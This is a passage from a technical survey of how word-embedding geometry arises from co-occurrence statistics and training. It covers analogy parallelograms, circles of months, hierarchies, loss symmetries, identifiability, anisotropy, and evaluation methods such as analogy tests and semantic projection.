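The paraphrase error measures how the words found around both "king" and "woman" differ from those found around both "man" and "queen". The dependence error arises because the two words in each pair do not occur independently. The equation is an identity, so it explains analogies only if the errors are small or cancel out. In that case, the relation also holds for short embeddings if they are produced from the long vectors by a linear map, which preserves sums and differences.

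*What the Vec?* points out that word2vec's loss compresses the vectors in a non-linear way, and tests a linear alternative. On a small sample of Wikipedia, vectors fitted to PMI by least squares answered 42.5% of the analogy questions, against 28.3% for word2vec. In the larger comparison by Karkada and colleagues, word2vec did far better than vectors fitted to plain PMI. The corpora differed greatly in size, and a least-squares fit depends heavily on the values assigned to word pairs that never co-occur, so the two results don't show whether the linear alternative helps.

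The paraphrase account has a more basic problem. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, measured its error terms on text8, a sample of 100 million characters from Wikipedia. Of the word pairs the account relies on, such as "king" and "woman", only 16% appeared together within a window of five words, and the errors are undefined for the rest. Yet word2vec, trained on the same text with the same window, solved analogies about as well as expected.

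Allen and Hospedales had assumed a corpus and window large enough to avoid missing counts. So Fournier and Dunbar also looked at the pairs that did occur together. For each one, they took all 100 million pairs that can be made from the 10,000 most common words and ranked them by how closely they paraphrased it. If paraphrase explained analogies, the pair that completes the analogy should rank near the top, but its average rank was between 727,000 and 52 million, depending on the type of analogy.

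This is strong evidence against paraphrase as the reason trained vectors solve analogies. The attribute model doesn't have this problem because it uses only associations between individual words, which are also all that word2vec learns from. It doesn't depend on what appears near "king" and "woman" together.

Fournier and Dunbar report that in real embeddings, the steps within matched pairs, such as "jump" to "jumped" and "walk" to "walked", are closer to perpendicular than to parallel, although they are more parallel than the steps within unmatched pairs. For both explanations, then, the exact parallelogram is an idealisation, and many relations are fairly far from it.

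### Circles from the calendar

Gender has two values in the attribute model, but the time of year is a position in a cycle. Karkada and colleagues' 2026 paper on symmetry replaces the yes-or-no attributes with such positions. They assume that the association between two months depends only on the time between them, so January and March are as strongly associated as June and August. They call this translation symmetry, because moving every month forward by the same amount leaves the table of associations unchanged. The associations between months in Wikipedia closely fit this assumption, and they weaken roughly exponentially as the months get further apart.

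The four seasons make a small example. Give each season an association of 1 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −1 with its opposite:

| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| spring | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| summer | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| autumn | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and 0. The two modes with eigenvalue 2 are (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 0, −1)/√2, which are a cosine and a sine sampled at four points. Multiplying each by the square root of its eigenvalue, √2, gives winter (1, 0), spring (0, 1), summer (−1, 0) and autumn (0, −1). These points lie on a circle of radius 1 in seasonal order, and their inner products reproduce the table exactly.

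The general case rests on an identity from school trigonometry. Place the twelve months round a circle in steps of φ = 30°, write C(d) for the association of two months d steps apart, and test whether the cosine of a month's angle θ is an eigenmode. To do this, we multiply each month's cosine by its association with the month at θ and add up the results. The months d steps ahead and d steps behind contribute

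C(d) [cos(θ + dφ) + cos(θ − dφ)] = 2 C(d) cos(dφ) · cos θ.

The right-hand side is cos θ multiplied by a number that is the same for every month. The sum over all distances is therefore also a fixed number times cos θ, which makes the cosine an eigenmode. The sine is also an eigenmode with the same eigenvalue, so plotting the two against each other gives a circle. Waves that repeat two or three times a year are eigenmodes too.

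Which waves dominate depends on how the association falls with distance. For an exponential fall, the squared amplitude of the wave with n cycles per year is, in the limit of many evenly spaced points and apart from a common factor,

aₙ² = 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²),

where σ is the range of the association in units of half a year. Slow waves are always larger than fast ones. If σ = 1, the yearly wave accounts for 3.7 times as much of the spread as the half-yearly wave. This is why a plot of the two largest directions shows a plain circle. A third direction brings in the half-yearly wave, which bends the circle into a saddle shaped like a potato crisp.

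Karkada and colleagues estimated σ from the co-occurrence table alone and compared the predicted curves with embeddings computed from Wikipedia. The frequencies and relative sizes of the waves matched well, but the overall scale usually did not, because the simplest version of the theory ignores the negative eigenvalues of M*. They also treated each of the 365 dates of the year as a single word, and the dates followed the predicted curves too.

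### Years, maps and linear probes

Years do not wrap round, so the range from 1700 to 2020 has two ends. The modes are still sines and cosines, but they no longer have to complete a whole number of cycles. With σ = 1, now measured in units of half the range, the slowest wave completes about 0.65 of a cycle over the full range. Plotting the two slowest waves against each other gives an open, horseshoe-like curve, and the faster waves add what earlier researchers called ripples. In the embeddings, the curve has visible kinks around the two World Wars. Wikipedia has far more text about those years than about others, so their associations depend on more than the distance between dates. The kinks are a useful check on the explanation because they appear just where its assumption of symmetry fails.

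Places have two coordinates. Karkada and colleagues built a table for the 48 contiguous US states in which association depends only on the distance between the states' centres. Because the states are unevenly spaced, there is no simple formula for the modes, so the researchers calculated them numerically. The largest modes vary slowly across the map. Embeddings from Wikipedia have similar large modes, although they also contain patterns unrelated to geography. The researchers chose the theory's two parameters by eye, but report that the modes look much the same for other values.

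These slow waves also explain a result that can look more impressive than it is. In 2024 Gurnee and Tegmark found that a linear probe, a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates, could recover the dates of events and the latitude and longitude of places from the internal vectors of language models. It might seem that such a model must store a number line or a map. But a sum of waves can approximate a straight line. For a position x between −1 and 1,

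x = (2/π) [sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …].

If a word's coordinates are sines and cosines of its position x, a probe only has to fit the weights that combine them into x. The first sine accounts for 61% of the variance in x, and the first five sines account for 89%.

Karkada and colleagues derived from this a bound on the error for positions that wrap round. With r components, the squared error of the best probe falls in proportion to 1/r in one dimension and 1/√r in two, so halving it takes twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map. They tested the prediction on the years from 1900 to 2020, training probes on 60 random years and testing them on the rest. The training error fell at about the predicted rate. When the number of components reached 60, the probes fitted the training years perfectly, but the error on the other years rose sharply. A standard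 penalty on large weights removed this peak.

A successful probe therefore shows that the vectors encode position, and smooth co-occurrence statistics are enough to produce that encoding. The probe can succeed even if the model has no single direction devoted to the year.

### Deleting every co-occurrence of two months

If the circle comes from the associations between months, erasing those associations should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tested this on a vocabulary of 25,000 words from Wikipedia. They replaced the observed co-occurrence of every pair of months with the value expected by chance, which set the table's entries for those pairs to zero. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the altered table.

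The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products of their vectors were close to the original associations that the researchers had erased.

Many other words are also seasonal. "Ski" appears with "December" more than with "August", and "beach" and "hurricane" do the opposite. January and February have similar associations with thousands of such words, so their vectors end up close together even if the two months never appear in the same sentence. The embeddings have 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, so they keep only the largest patterns. The seasonal pattern is one of these because it involves so many words.

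To make this precise, Karkada and colleagues suppose that each word i has a favourite time of year tᵢ and appears more often around that time. At a given time t, its probability is

P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − tᵢ)],

where g is a bump centred on zero that averages to zero over the year. Suppose also that, once the time of year is fixed, words occur independently of one another. Averaging over the year then gives

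P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)],

where K depends only on the gap between the two words' seasons. The translation symmetry that the theory had assumed for the months now follows from a common cause, and it extends to every seasonal word. With N such words, the eigenvalues of the seasonal modes are proportional to N. The months account for only 12 × 12 = 144 entries however large the vocabulary is, so in a large vocabulary deleting them hardly affects the leading modes.

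A much smaller experiment supports this explanation. The researchers recovered the months in order from a table of just the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, again with no entries linking one month to another. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the order disappeared. In a further test, the error shrank as they added more helper words, and it shrank faster with seasonal words than with random ones. They had picked the seasonal words by how strongly these aligned with the months' own embeddings, so any ten words that a person would call seasonal might not be enough.

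The experiment altered the table rather than the text, but this makes little difference for a model that learns only from the table. It also shows that co-occurrence explains the circle through the table as a whole, so someone who looked only at the entries between months could predict the wrong shape. The result also depends on the number of dimensions. If the embeddings had enough dimensions to reproduce the altered table exactly, the inner products between months would be the zeros that the researchers had put there.

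Karkada and colleagues combined the two models by giving each word both a season and a set of binary attributes that affect co-occurrence independently. The PMI is then the sum of a seasonal part and an attribute part, and the modes of one are at right angles to the modes of the other. One set of vectors can therefore contain a circle of months in some directions and parallelograms in others.

### Hierarchies of categories

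*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) extends the approach to chains of increasingly general categories, such as robin, bird and animal. Nava and Wyart measure the distance between two words as the number of links between them in WordNet, a database that links English nouns to more general ones. In Wikipedia, the average association between two words falls to about 29% of its previous value with each additional link. The theory replaces every association with the average for its distance, and assumes a regular tree in which each category splits into two.

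The earlier table for "cherry", "pie", "digital" and "computer" was a small hierarchy of this kind, with two topics of two words each. Nava and Wyart's trees also include category names. In one, "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish".

Symmetry again determines the modes. Swapping the entire plant and animal branches, or just "bird" and "fish", leaves all the distances in the tree unchanged. The modes can therefore be of two types. Some give the same value to all words at the same level of the tree. The others are contrasts, which give opposite values to the two branches below one category and zero to everything outside it. Nava and Wyart prove that the leading contrast of a larger branch never has a smaller eigenvalue than that of a smaller branch, so broad distinctions come before finer ones.

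With the rate of decay they fitted to Wikipedia, the organism tree has these leading eigenvalues:

| Mode | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All seven words, same sign | 3.47 |
| Plants against animals | 2.71 |
| Flower against tree | 1.80 |
| Bird against fish | 1.80 |

The last two are equal, so any mixture of them is an equally valid mode, and a plot of real embeddings may show both splits blended in one direction. Nava and Wyart therefore compared sets of leading modes rather than single modes. They sampled 15-word trees from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each of 21 top-level categories. They then measured how far the leading modes of the Wikipedia embeddings overlapped with the predicted ones. The overlap was clearly greater than when they shuffled the words across the vocabulary or within each tree. It was also above chance for most of the 144 categories that had enough words for seven-word trees.

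Nava and Wyart tested the theory on a simplified version of the language. They kept only one parent for each noun that has several in WordNet, filtered out ambiguous word senses, and sampled only trees with exactly two branches at each split. In irregular trees, the modes separate less cleanly. The theory also describes the broad splits better than the fine ones, because individual word pairs deviate considerably from the average for their distance.

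### The same shapes in language models

Transformers contain similar shapes, although these derivations don't involve transformers. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the residual stream at the last token. The months formed a circle, the years an open curve and the states a map. EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns whole texts into vectors, produced a similar map. Some features of the shapes came from the way Gemma splits text into tokens. It splits years into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar vectors, and its largest mode for the states mainly distinguished names that are two tokens long, such as "New York".

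Nava and Wyart found the predicted splits at well above chance in the output vectors of the related model Gemma 2B. The match was much weaker, though still above chance, in the middle layers of Gemma and of a small Llama model. Nava and Wyart gave these models single words rather than sentences, and did not search for the layer or prompt that would work best.

Nava and Wyart also re-examined a pattern in Gemma's vectors. The step from the vector for a category to the vector for one of its subcategories is roughly perpendicular to the category's vector. Park and colleagues had argued that this is useful because a change from "bird" to "fish" should leave "animal" alone. Vectors that Nava and Wyart built from the co-occurrence theory alone had almost the same property, so the pattern isn't evidence that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies, though the model may still use it.

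For language models, the evidence is that the shapes match. These studies did not retrain Gemma on altered text, and nobody has derived a transformer's residual stream from the co-occurrence table. The simplest hypothesis is that these models learn word-pair statistics along with everything else. Karkada and colleagues cite experiments in which language models learned such simple statistics before more complicated ones.

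The theory does not explain how a model uses context to handle ambiguous words such as "May". Because "May" is also a common verb, its single vector in a word2vec-like model mixes the two uses and lies off the circle. Karkada and colleagues had to exclude it when they computed the directions for their plots. Gemma also places "May" off the circle in every layer when given the word by itself. But after "The month of the year is", the distortion fades from layer to layer, and "May" moves towards its place between April and June. A static vector cannot change with the sentence, so this correction must come from the layers.

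## What the loss leaves undetermined

The derivation of word vectors from the co-occurrence table used a simplified model with one vector per word. Word2vec gives each word two, a word vector and a context vector, and its loss depends only on the inner products between word vectors and context vectors. Many different sets of vectors have the same inner products, so the loss has many equally good minima, and their geometries can be very different.

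### One set of predictions, many geometries

Suppose two words have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their inner product is 1 − 1 = 0, so their cosine is 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every word vector by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every context vector by 3, the two word vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1). A context vector (a, b) becomes (a/3, b), and its inner product with the first word is 3 × a/3 + b = a + b, the same as before. Its inner products with the other words are also unchanged, so the predictions and the loss stay the same. But the two word vectors now have an inner product of 9 − 1 = 8 and lengths of √10, so their cosine is 0.8.

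The same trick works with any invertible matrix A. Replace each word vector w by Aw and each context vector c by (A⁻¹)ᵀc, and

(Aw) · ((A⁻¹)ᵀc) = w · c.

Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, point out that GloVe has this freedom too. Rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale are harmless because they leave every cosine unchanged. That leaves d(d+1)/2 − 1 independent ways to distort the geometry of d-dimensional vectors, or 45,149 for a typical embedding with 300 dimensions. Mu, Yang and Zheng (2018), in *Revisiting Skip-Gram Negative Sampling Model with Rectification*, show how extreme the distortion can be by moving three well-separated word vectors almost onto a single line without changing the loss.

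Applying an invertible matrix to the embeddings preserves sums and differences, so if king − man + woman equals queen before the change, it does afterwards. Parallel steps stay parallel, and a linear probe works as well as before once its weights are adjusted. The matrix does not generally preserve angles, lengths or nearest neighbours. A circle of months becomes an ellipse, which keeps the months in order but may be so flat that it looks like a line when plotted. An exact parallelogram is therefore a more robust finding than a round circle.

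Carrington and colleagues used this freedom to raise benchmark scores. They stretched each of the 300 axes of published word2vec vectors by an amount chosen to improve agreement with human similarity ratings. The correlation rose from 0.700 to 0.797 on WordSim353 and from 0.441 to 0.583 on SimLex-999, a similar collection. They tuned the 300 stretch factors on the same few hundred word pairs that they scored, so the stretched embeddings are not better in any useful sense. But the word2vec loss is the same for the original and stretched vectors, so a gap of this size between two published embeddings need not mean that one method learned more from the text.

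### The objection to cosine similarity

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies recommender systems, which learn vectors for users and for items such as films so that the inner products predict which items a user will choose. It warns practitioners that, in these models, the meaning of the cosine between two items depends on the penalty that designers add to the loss to prevent overfitting.

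If the penalty applies to the product of the two tables, stretching one and shrinking the other leaves the loss unchanged, and the cosines are arbitrary. With as many dimensions as items, one optimal solution gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. If the penalty applies to each table separately, the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues illustrated the difference with simulated data on 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups. Three rescalings of one solution made identical predictions but showed very different patterns of similarity between items. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique cosines from the separate penalty are the best measure of meaning.

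*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem is the training objective. Some models, such as CLIP, which matches images with captions, keep every vector at length 1 during training. Stretching an axis would normally break that constraint, so the axes can no longer be stretched freely. Normalising the vectors only after training doesn't fix the problem, because any stretch has already changed the angles between them.

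This is broadly right, but the proof overlooks some exceptions. Scaled to length 1, the vectors in the example above are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Multiplying their first coordinates by √1.5 and their second by √0.5 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Both still have length 1, but their cosine has changed from 0 to 0.5. Bouhsine considers only stretches along the axes, and for those, such exceptions do not occur with a realistic vocabulary. Ruling them out for every invertible matrix takes more vectors, at least d(d+1)/2 if the constraint applies to only one of the two tables, or about 45,000 in 300 dimensions.

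Another remedy is to fix in advance the context vectors of as many words as there are dimensions. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* shows that this removes all the freedom from skip-gram.

That 2025 paper notes that any choice of words will do. Fixing their vectors makes separate training runs comparable, but the angles then depend on the vectors chosen.

### Hidden layers in the shape of an elephant

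In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) examined how much freedom a network has in arranging its vectors when it must solve a task. They studied two-layer linear networks, the simplest networks with a hidden layer. Such a network multiplies an input x by a matrix W₁ to get a hidden vector, then multiplies that by a second matrix W₂ to get the output. If the inputs are one-hot vectors, W₁ is an embedding table. They derived formulas for all the pairs of matrices that reach the lowest possible error on the training data. The formulas apply to any training data, regardless of how training found the pair.

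In their example, the network learns where each item belongs in a hierarchy of categories. The general family of optimal solutions allows almost any arrangement of the hidden vectors, so they picked a solution whose vectors form an elephant when plotted. The network still gives the right output for every item, although the elephant has nothing to do with the hierarchy.

The optimal solutions with the smallest weights have far less freedom. They all share one Gram matrix, and the training data determine it. Take two items with one-hot inputs and desired outputs (2, 1) and (1, 2). The network could leave the inputs unchanged in the first layer and do all the work in the second, which gives the items a cosine of 0. It could also do all the work in the first layer, so that the hidden vectors equal the outputs and have a cosine of 0.8. Either way, the squared weights add up to 12. The smallest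 possible total is 8, which requires the two layers to share the work equally, and then the Gram matrix must be

| | item 1 | item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| item 1 | 2 | 1 |
| item 2 | 1 | 2 |

with a cosine of 0.5. Only rotations and reflections of the hidden vectors remain free. The closed-form solution for word vectors makes the same equal split when it scales each mode by the square root of its eigenvalue.

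Why would a network end up with one of these solutions? Good performance on new data is no reason, because it depends only on the product W₂W₁, and every way of dividing the work between the layers has the same product. Robustness to noisy inputs fails for the same reason. If the noise has variance σ², it adds an expected error of

(σ²/2) × (sum of the squared entries of W₂W₁),

which again involves only the product. Noise in the weights is different. The hidden vectors multiply any error in W₂, and W₂ multiplies any error in W₁, so the damage grows with the size of both. Braun and colleagues proved that the solutions most robust to this kind of noise are those that minimise the combined size of the hidden vectors and W₂. These solutions also have a unique Gram matrix fixed by the task, and for inputs like those in the two-item example they coincide with the smallest-weight solutions.

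The freedom that the loss leaves matters for anyone who reads information out of a network. Braun and colleagues trained a linear decoder on networks' hidden vectors, then moved the networks step by step through their optimal solutions. The decoder soon failed, although the networks' performance on the task stayed optimal throughout.

Nonlinear networks have less of this freedom. A common design, the ReLU network, sets negative hidden values to zero, so even a rotation of the hidden layer usually changes the output. Some changes still preserve the output, such as doubling a neuron's incoming weights while halving its outgoing ones, or adding neurons with no outgoing weights. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then altered it until the hidden vectors of 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants. Every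 training image kept its predicted label, though the scores behind the labels could change. The researchers also produced a Gram matrix unrelated to the task using only transformations that preserve the outputs exactly. Most of the networks altered in this way lost accuracy faster than the original when noise was added to the weights, in line with the linear theory. Nobody has fully described the optimal solutions of nonlinear networks, even those with two layers.

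No comparable experiment exists for transformers, but two common design features limit the freedom to stretch. Most models rescale the residual-stream vector to a standard length before each layer. Stretching an axis would change that length by a different factor for different tokens, which the later matrices cannot undo. In models with weight tying, the same table cannot be both stretched for reading and shrunk for predicting, so only rotations and reflections remain. These limits apply to exact symmetries, so two transformers with nearly the same outputs could still have quite different internal geometries.

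### Why trained vectors are repeatable anyway

The initialization and the optimizer's update rule both narrow the set of embedding vectors that training can reach. If the loss were the only constraint, separate training runs could produce very different geometries.

On a single axis with word coordinate u and context coordinate v, the loss depends on the product uv. Gradient descent changes u at the rate gv and v at the rate gu, where g is the negative derivative of the loss with respect to uv. Both u² and v² then change at the rate 2guv, so u² − v² stays constant throughout training. If the best product is 4, and u starts at 0.01 and v at 0.02, both end up within 0.0001 of 2. If u starts at 3 and v at 0, they end up at about 3.24 and 1.23, so some of the initial imbalance remains.

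Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, state the same law for whole matrices under gradient descent with very small steps. Starting from small random values therefore leads to word and context tables of almost equal size along every direction, so only rotations and reflections remain undetermined. The theory of word2vec-like models could predict the geometry from the text for the same reason, since it assumed a small start as well as a single vector per word.

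Weight decay, a penalty on the squares of all the parameters, also selects the same balanced solution. If the word vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the context vectors are the same, the squares add up to 8. After the stretch by 3 they add up to 22.2, so the penalty is lower for the original vectors. Mu and colleagues proved that with such a penalty, the only invertible matrices that turn one optimal skip-gram solution into another are rotations and reflections. On a Wikipedia sample of 128 million tokens, the penalty made no difference to analogy accuracy at 100 dimensions, but at 1,000 dimensions it raised accuracy from 66.2% to 68.2%. Some of this gain may come from reduced overfitting.

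Results from trained models suggest that training favors a particular minimum of the loss. Trained word2vec vectors had nearly the same leading directions as the closed-form solution, which would not happen if training reached a minimum at random. Carrington and colleagues applied 1,000 random distortions to published GloVe vectors and compared the results with the originals. The originals scored near the top of the range when tested against human similarity ratings, but the comparison favored them because some distortions nearly erased whole coordinates.

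Even when word vectors are repeatable, they depend on the training procedure as well as the text. Training from large initial weights without weight decay could produce a different geometry from the same corpus and loss.

### What equal predictions guarantee

Suppose two language models give exactly the same probabilities for every next token in every context. Identifiability theory studies how much their internal vectors must then have in common. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that the vectors must match up to an invertible linear map.

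The proof is short. Write f(x) for the model's final vector after a context x, and g(a) for the output vector of token a. The model's score for a token is the inner product of the two, so for any pair of tokens

log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = (g(a) − g(b)) · f(x).

The left-hand side is the same in both models, so the right-hand side must be too. Each pair of tokens gives one linear equation relating the two models' final vectors. With d dimensions, d pairs whose output vectors have linearly independent differences are enough to solve for one model's final vector in terms of the other's, and the same matrix relates them in every context. The output vectors must be varied enough to supply those pairs, which is a mild requirement for a model like GPT-2, whose vocabulary is far larger than its number of dimensions.

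The theorem covers the final vectors and the output table, but not the input embeddings or the middle layers, where different computations can lead to the same predictions. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that after the best linear alignment, the models' last layers were much more alike than three earlier layers were.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, extended the result to models with different numbers of dimensions and to models whose vectors don't fill the whole space. In that case, the linear match holds only for the parts of the vectors that affect the predictions, and the rest can be anything. They also showed what parallel steps between output vectors mean. Within the part that matters, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" exactly when

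log [p(easy | x) / p(easiest | x)] = β × log [p(lucky | x) / p(luckiest | x)]

for every context x, with a fixed number β. This kind of parallelism is a fact about the model's predictions, so every model with the same predictions has it. The same goes, under some conditions, for several other linear properties, including the success of certain linear probes.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the parallel steps will be visible in a plot. If the irrelevant parts of the vectors varied a lot, they would dominate the leading principal components and hide the pattern. Since published plots do show parallel steps, Marconato and colleagues conclude that something outside their theory, perhaps the training algorithm or the architecture, keeps the irrelevant parts small.

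No two separately trained models produce exactly equal probabilities. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) showed that near-equality does not guarantee similar vectors if it is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The paper constructs pairs of models with output vectors of very large magnitude, which make each model almost certain of one answer. Once both models give that answer a probability of 0.9999, the arrangement of the other answers hardly affects the divergence, so the two models can have vectors that no linear map connects. Image classifiers trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset showed a similar effect, with about the same accuracy but dissimilar vectors. The construction relies on near-certainty, so it may matter less for ordinary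 text, where several next tokens are often plausible.

In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), Nielsen and colleagues use a stricter measure, based on differences between the models' raw scores, that still accounts for unlikely answers. They proved that if two models are close by this measure, a linear map can approximately turn one model's vectors into the other's. When they trained small models to copy larger ones on synthetic and image data, matching the scores in this way also preserved more of the concepts that a linear probe could find. The two models' vectors can still differ by a linear map, which is the kind of difference that changed a cosine of 0 into 0.8.

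### Cones, frequent words and optimisers

Some features of trained vectors depend more on the training procedure than on word meanings. In 2017 Mimno and Thompson found that word2vec's word vectors all point in roughly the same direction, while its context vectors point the opposite way. How closely the vectors aligned depended on the ratio of true to random neighbours in training, and GloVe vectors did not show this alignment.

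The word vectors may form a cone because the target inner product is PMI − log k. With k = 5, two unrelated words have a target of −log 5 ≈ −1.61. The model can easily make almost every inner product negative by giving all the word vectors a shared component and all the context vectors the opposite one. The width of the cone is partly arbitrary. The stretch that moved (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (3, 1) and (3, −1) turned two perpendicular vectors into a fairly narrow cone without changing the predictions.

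Researchers call such uneven use of directions anisotropy. It makes cosine similarity hard to interpret, because even unrelated words have a high cosine when their vectors lie in a narrow cone. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check of whether cosine similarity is reliable for a given model.

Word frequency also affects cosine similarity. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) examined contextual vectors for 2,710 pairs of word uses with the same meaning. Each doubling of a word's frequency lowered the expected cosine by about 0.01, so a word a thousand times as common as another would score about 0.1 lower for the same agreement in meaning. Frequency and the other factors in the analysis together explained only about a quarter of the variation in cosine.

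For language models, one possible cause is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. After a context with final vector h, plain gradient descent moves each token's output vector by an amount proportional to (y − p)h, where p is the token's predicted probability and y is 1 for the actual next token and 0 for all others. The y's and the p's each sum to 1 across the vocabulary, so the moves cancel out and the average output vector doesn't change.

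Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, divides each move by a running estimate of its usual size. Suppose three tokens have moves of 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1 times h, which add up to zero. If the usual move is 0.05 for the third token, which is rare, and 0.5 for the other two, Adam's moves are proportional to 1, −0.8 and −2. These add up to −1.8, so the average vector drifts. In a model with a separate output table, the loss does not correct this drift, because adding the same vector to every output vector changes all the scores by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. In 2025 Felix and Tobias Stollenwerk argued that this scaling is a cause of anisotropy in language models, and reported better embeddings from a version of Adam that scales all tokens alike.

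The optimiser can also change the order in which a model learns its patterns. Sabanayagam and Lucey analysed this for products of matrices that start small and already line up with the target. Under gradient descent, the model learns the large modes first, as in word2vec-like models. Muon, a newer optimiser used for some very large models, makes every mode grow at the same speed in each matrix, so the small modes reach their targets first. In the earlier table for "cherry", "pie", "digital" and "computer", the topic mode had an eigenvalue of 4 and the fine distinctions had eigenvalues of 0.2. Each mode has to grow to the square root of its eigenvalue in each matrix, so under Muon the fine distinctions would take less than a quarter as long to learn as the topic mode.

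With unlimited training and enough dimensions, both optimisers reach the same product in this setting, so the difference matters for models whose training stops early. The analysis leaves out the noise of real training. Engineers who use Muon also commonly train embedding tables with Adam.

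## Methods for reading structure from an embedding space

The text and the training procedure both shape an embedding, so a researcher who finds a pattern in it has to rule out more mundane explanations before attributing the pattern to meaning. Researchers usually do this with a control, a comparison that shows what the same method returns when the proposed explanation is false. All the methods described here analyze vectors extracted from a model, so their results concern what the vectors encode.

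### Nearest neighbours

The simplest method is to compute the cosine similarity between one word and every other word in the vocabulary, and list the words with the highest scores. These neighbours usually appear in similar contexts. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) give the example of "nurse", which is close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The list doesn't show whether these words are close because they are all jobs or because writers associate them all with women.

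A list of a word's nearest neighbors always has a top entry, even when the vectors are random. If the vectors lie in a narrow cone, that entry's cosine similarity to the word is also high. Comparing this similarity with those of randomly chosen word pairs, matched for frequency, shows whether it is unusually high.

It also helps to choose the words before looking. In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced a test that starts from two groups of target words, such as male and female first names, and two groups of attribute words, such as words for careers and for family. Each name gets a score,

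s(name) = average cosine with the career words − average cosine with the family words,

and the result is the difference between the two groups' total scores. Shuffling the names between the groups shows how often chance alone would produce a difference as large. With eight names in each group, there are 12,870 ways to split them.

### The analogy test

The standard analogy test takes three words, such as "debug", "debugging" and "scream", and looks for a fourth that relates to "scream" as "debugging" relates to "debug". If a and a* are the first pair and b is the third word, the answer is the word x with the highest value of

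cos(x, a* − a + b).

In practice, programs exclude a, a* and b as answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured the effect of this exclusion using word2vec vectors and 14 standard categories of analogy. Without it, the answer was b ("scream" in the example) in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%.

A short calculation shows why. Scale all the word vectors to length 1, and let b* be the correct answer. Then b* beats b only if

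(b* − b) · (a* − a) > ½ ‖b* − b‖².

If the two steps are equally long, the cosine between them has to be above 0.5, so the angle has to be less than 60°. Few real pairs have an angle that small. Fournier and Dunbar found that the steps are closer to perpendicular, and *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) concludes that they are too dissimilar to support the arithmetic.

Once the program excludes b, it may return the right word only because that word is b's nearest neighbour. Linzen therefore compared the full method with versions that ignore part of the question. On vectors trained with a window of five words, the full method got 60% right, ignoring a got 31%, and returning b's nearest neighbour got 24%. For plurals, the nearest neighbour alone was right 70% of the time, and even taking a step in the opposite direction gave the plural in 45% of cases.

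Reversing the questions is another check, because a consistent step should work equally well in both directions. For US cities, accuracy was 69% when going from city to state but fell to 17% when going from state to city. Some drop was likely because many cities share a state, but accuracy on well-known capitals also fell, from 90% to 53%. Across categories, the change in the full method's accuracy had a correlation of 0.72 with the change in the nearest-neighbour version's accuracy.

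An analogy score thus depends on both how parallel the steps are and how close the answer already was, so comparing embeddings by their scores can mislead. Of the three embeddings that Linzen tested, the one with the lowest score, 53%, had the largest margin over the nearest-neighbour version, and so the best evidence of consistent steps.

In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) compared the parallelogram model of analogy with people's ratings of how similar two relations are. The model captured some relations better than others, and they traced part of the mismatch to geometric constraints that hold in any vector space.

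### Projection onto an axis between opposite words

Cosine similarity gives each pair of words a single number, so it cannot show that dolphins and alligators are similar in size but very different in how dangerous they are. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic projection*, recovered these separate judgments by placing words along an axis between opposites. For size, they subtracted each of the vectors for "small", "little" and "tiny" from each of those for "large", "big" and "huge", then averaged the nine differences to get an axis s. The position of a word with vector w on this axis is the inner product w · s.

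They tested 300-dimensional GloVe vectors on 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by size or sports by danger, against ratings from about 25 people each. The median correlation was 0.47. A perfect score was out of reach because people did not fully agree with one another, and one person's ratings typically correlated at 0.76 with the average of the others'. Correlations between the vectors and the ratings ranged from 0.94 for first names by gender to −0.15 for cities by cost.

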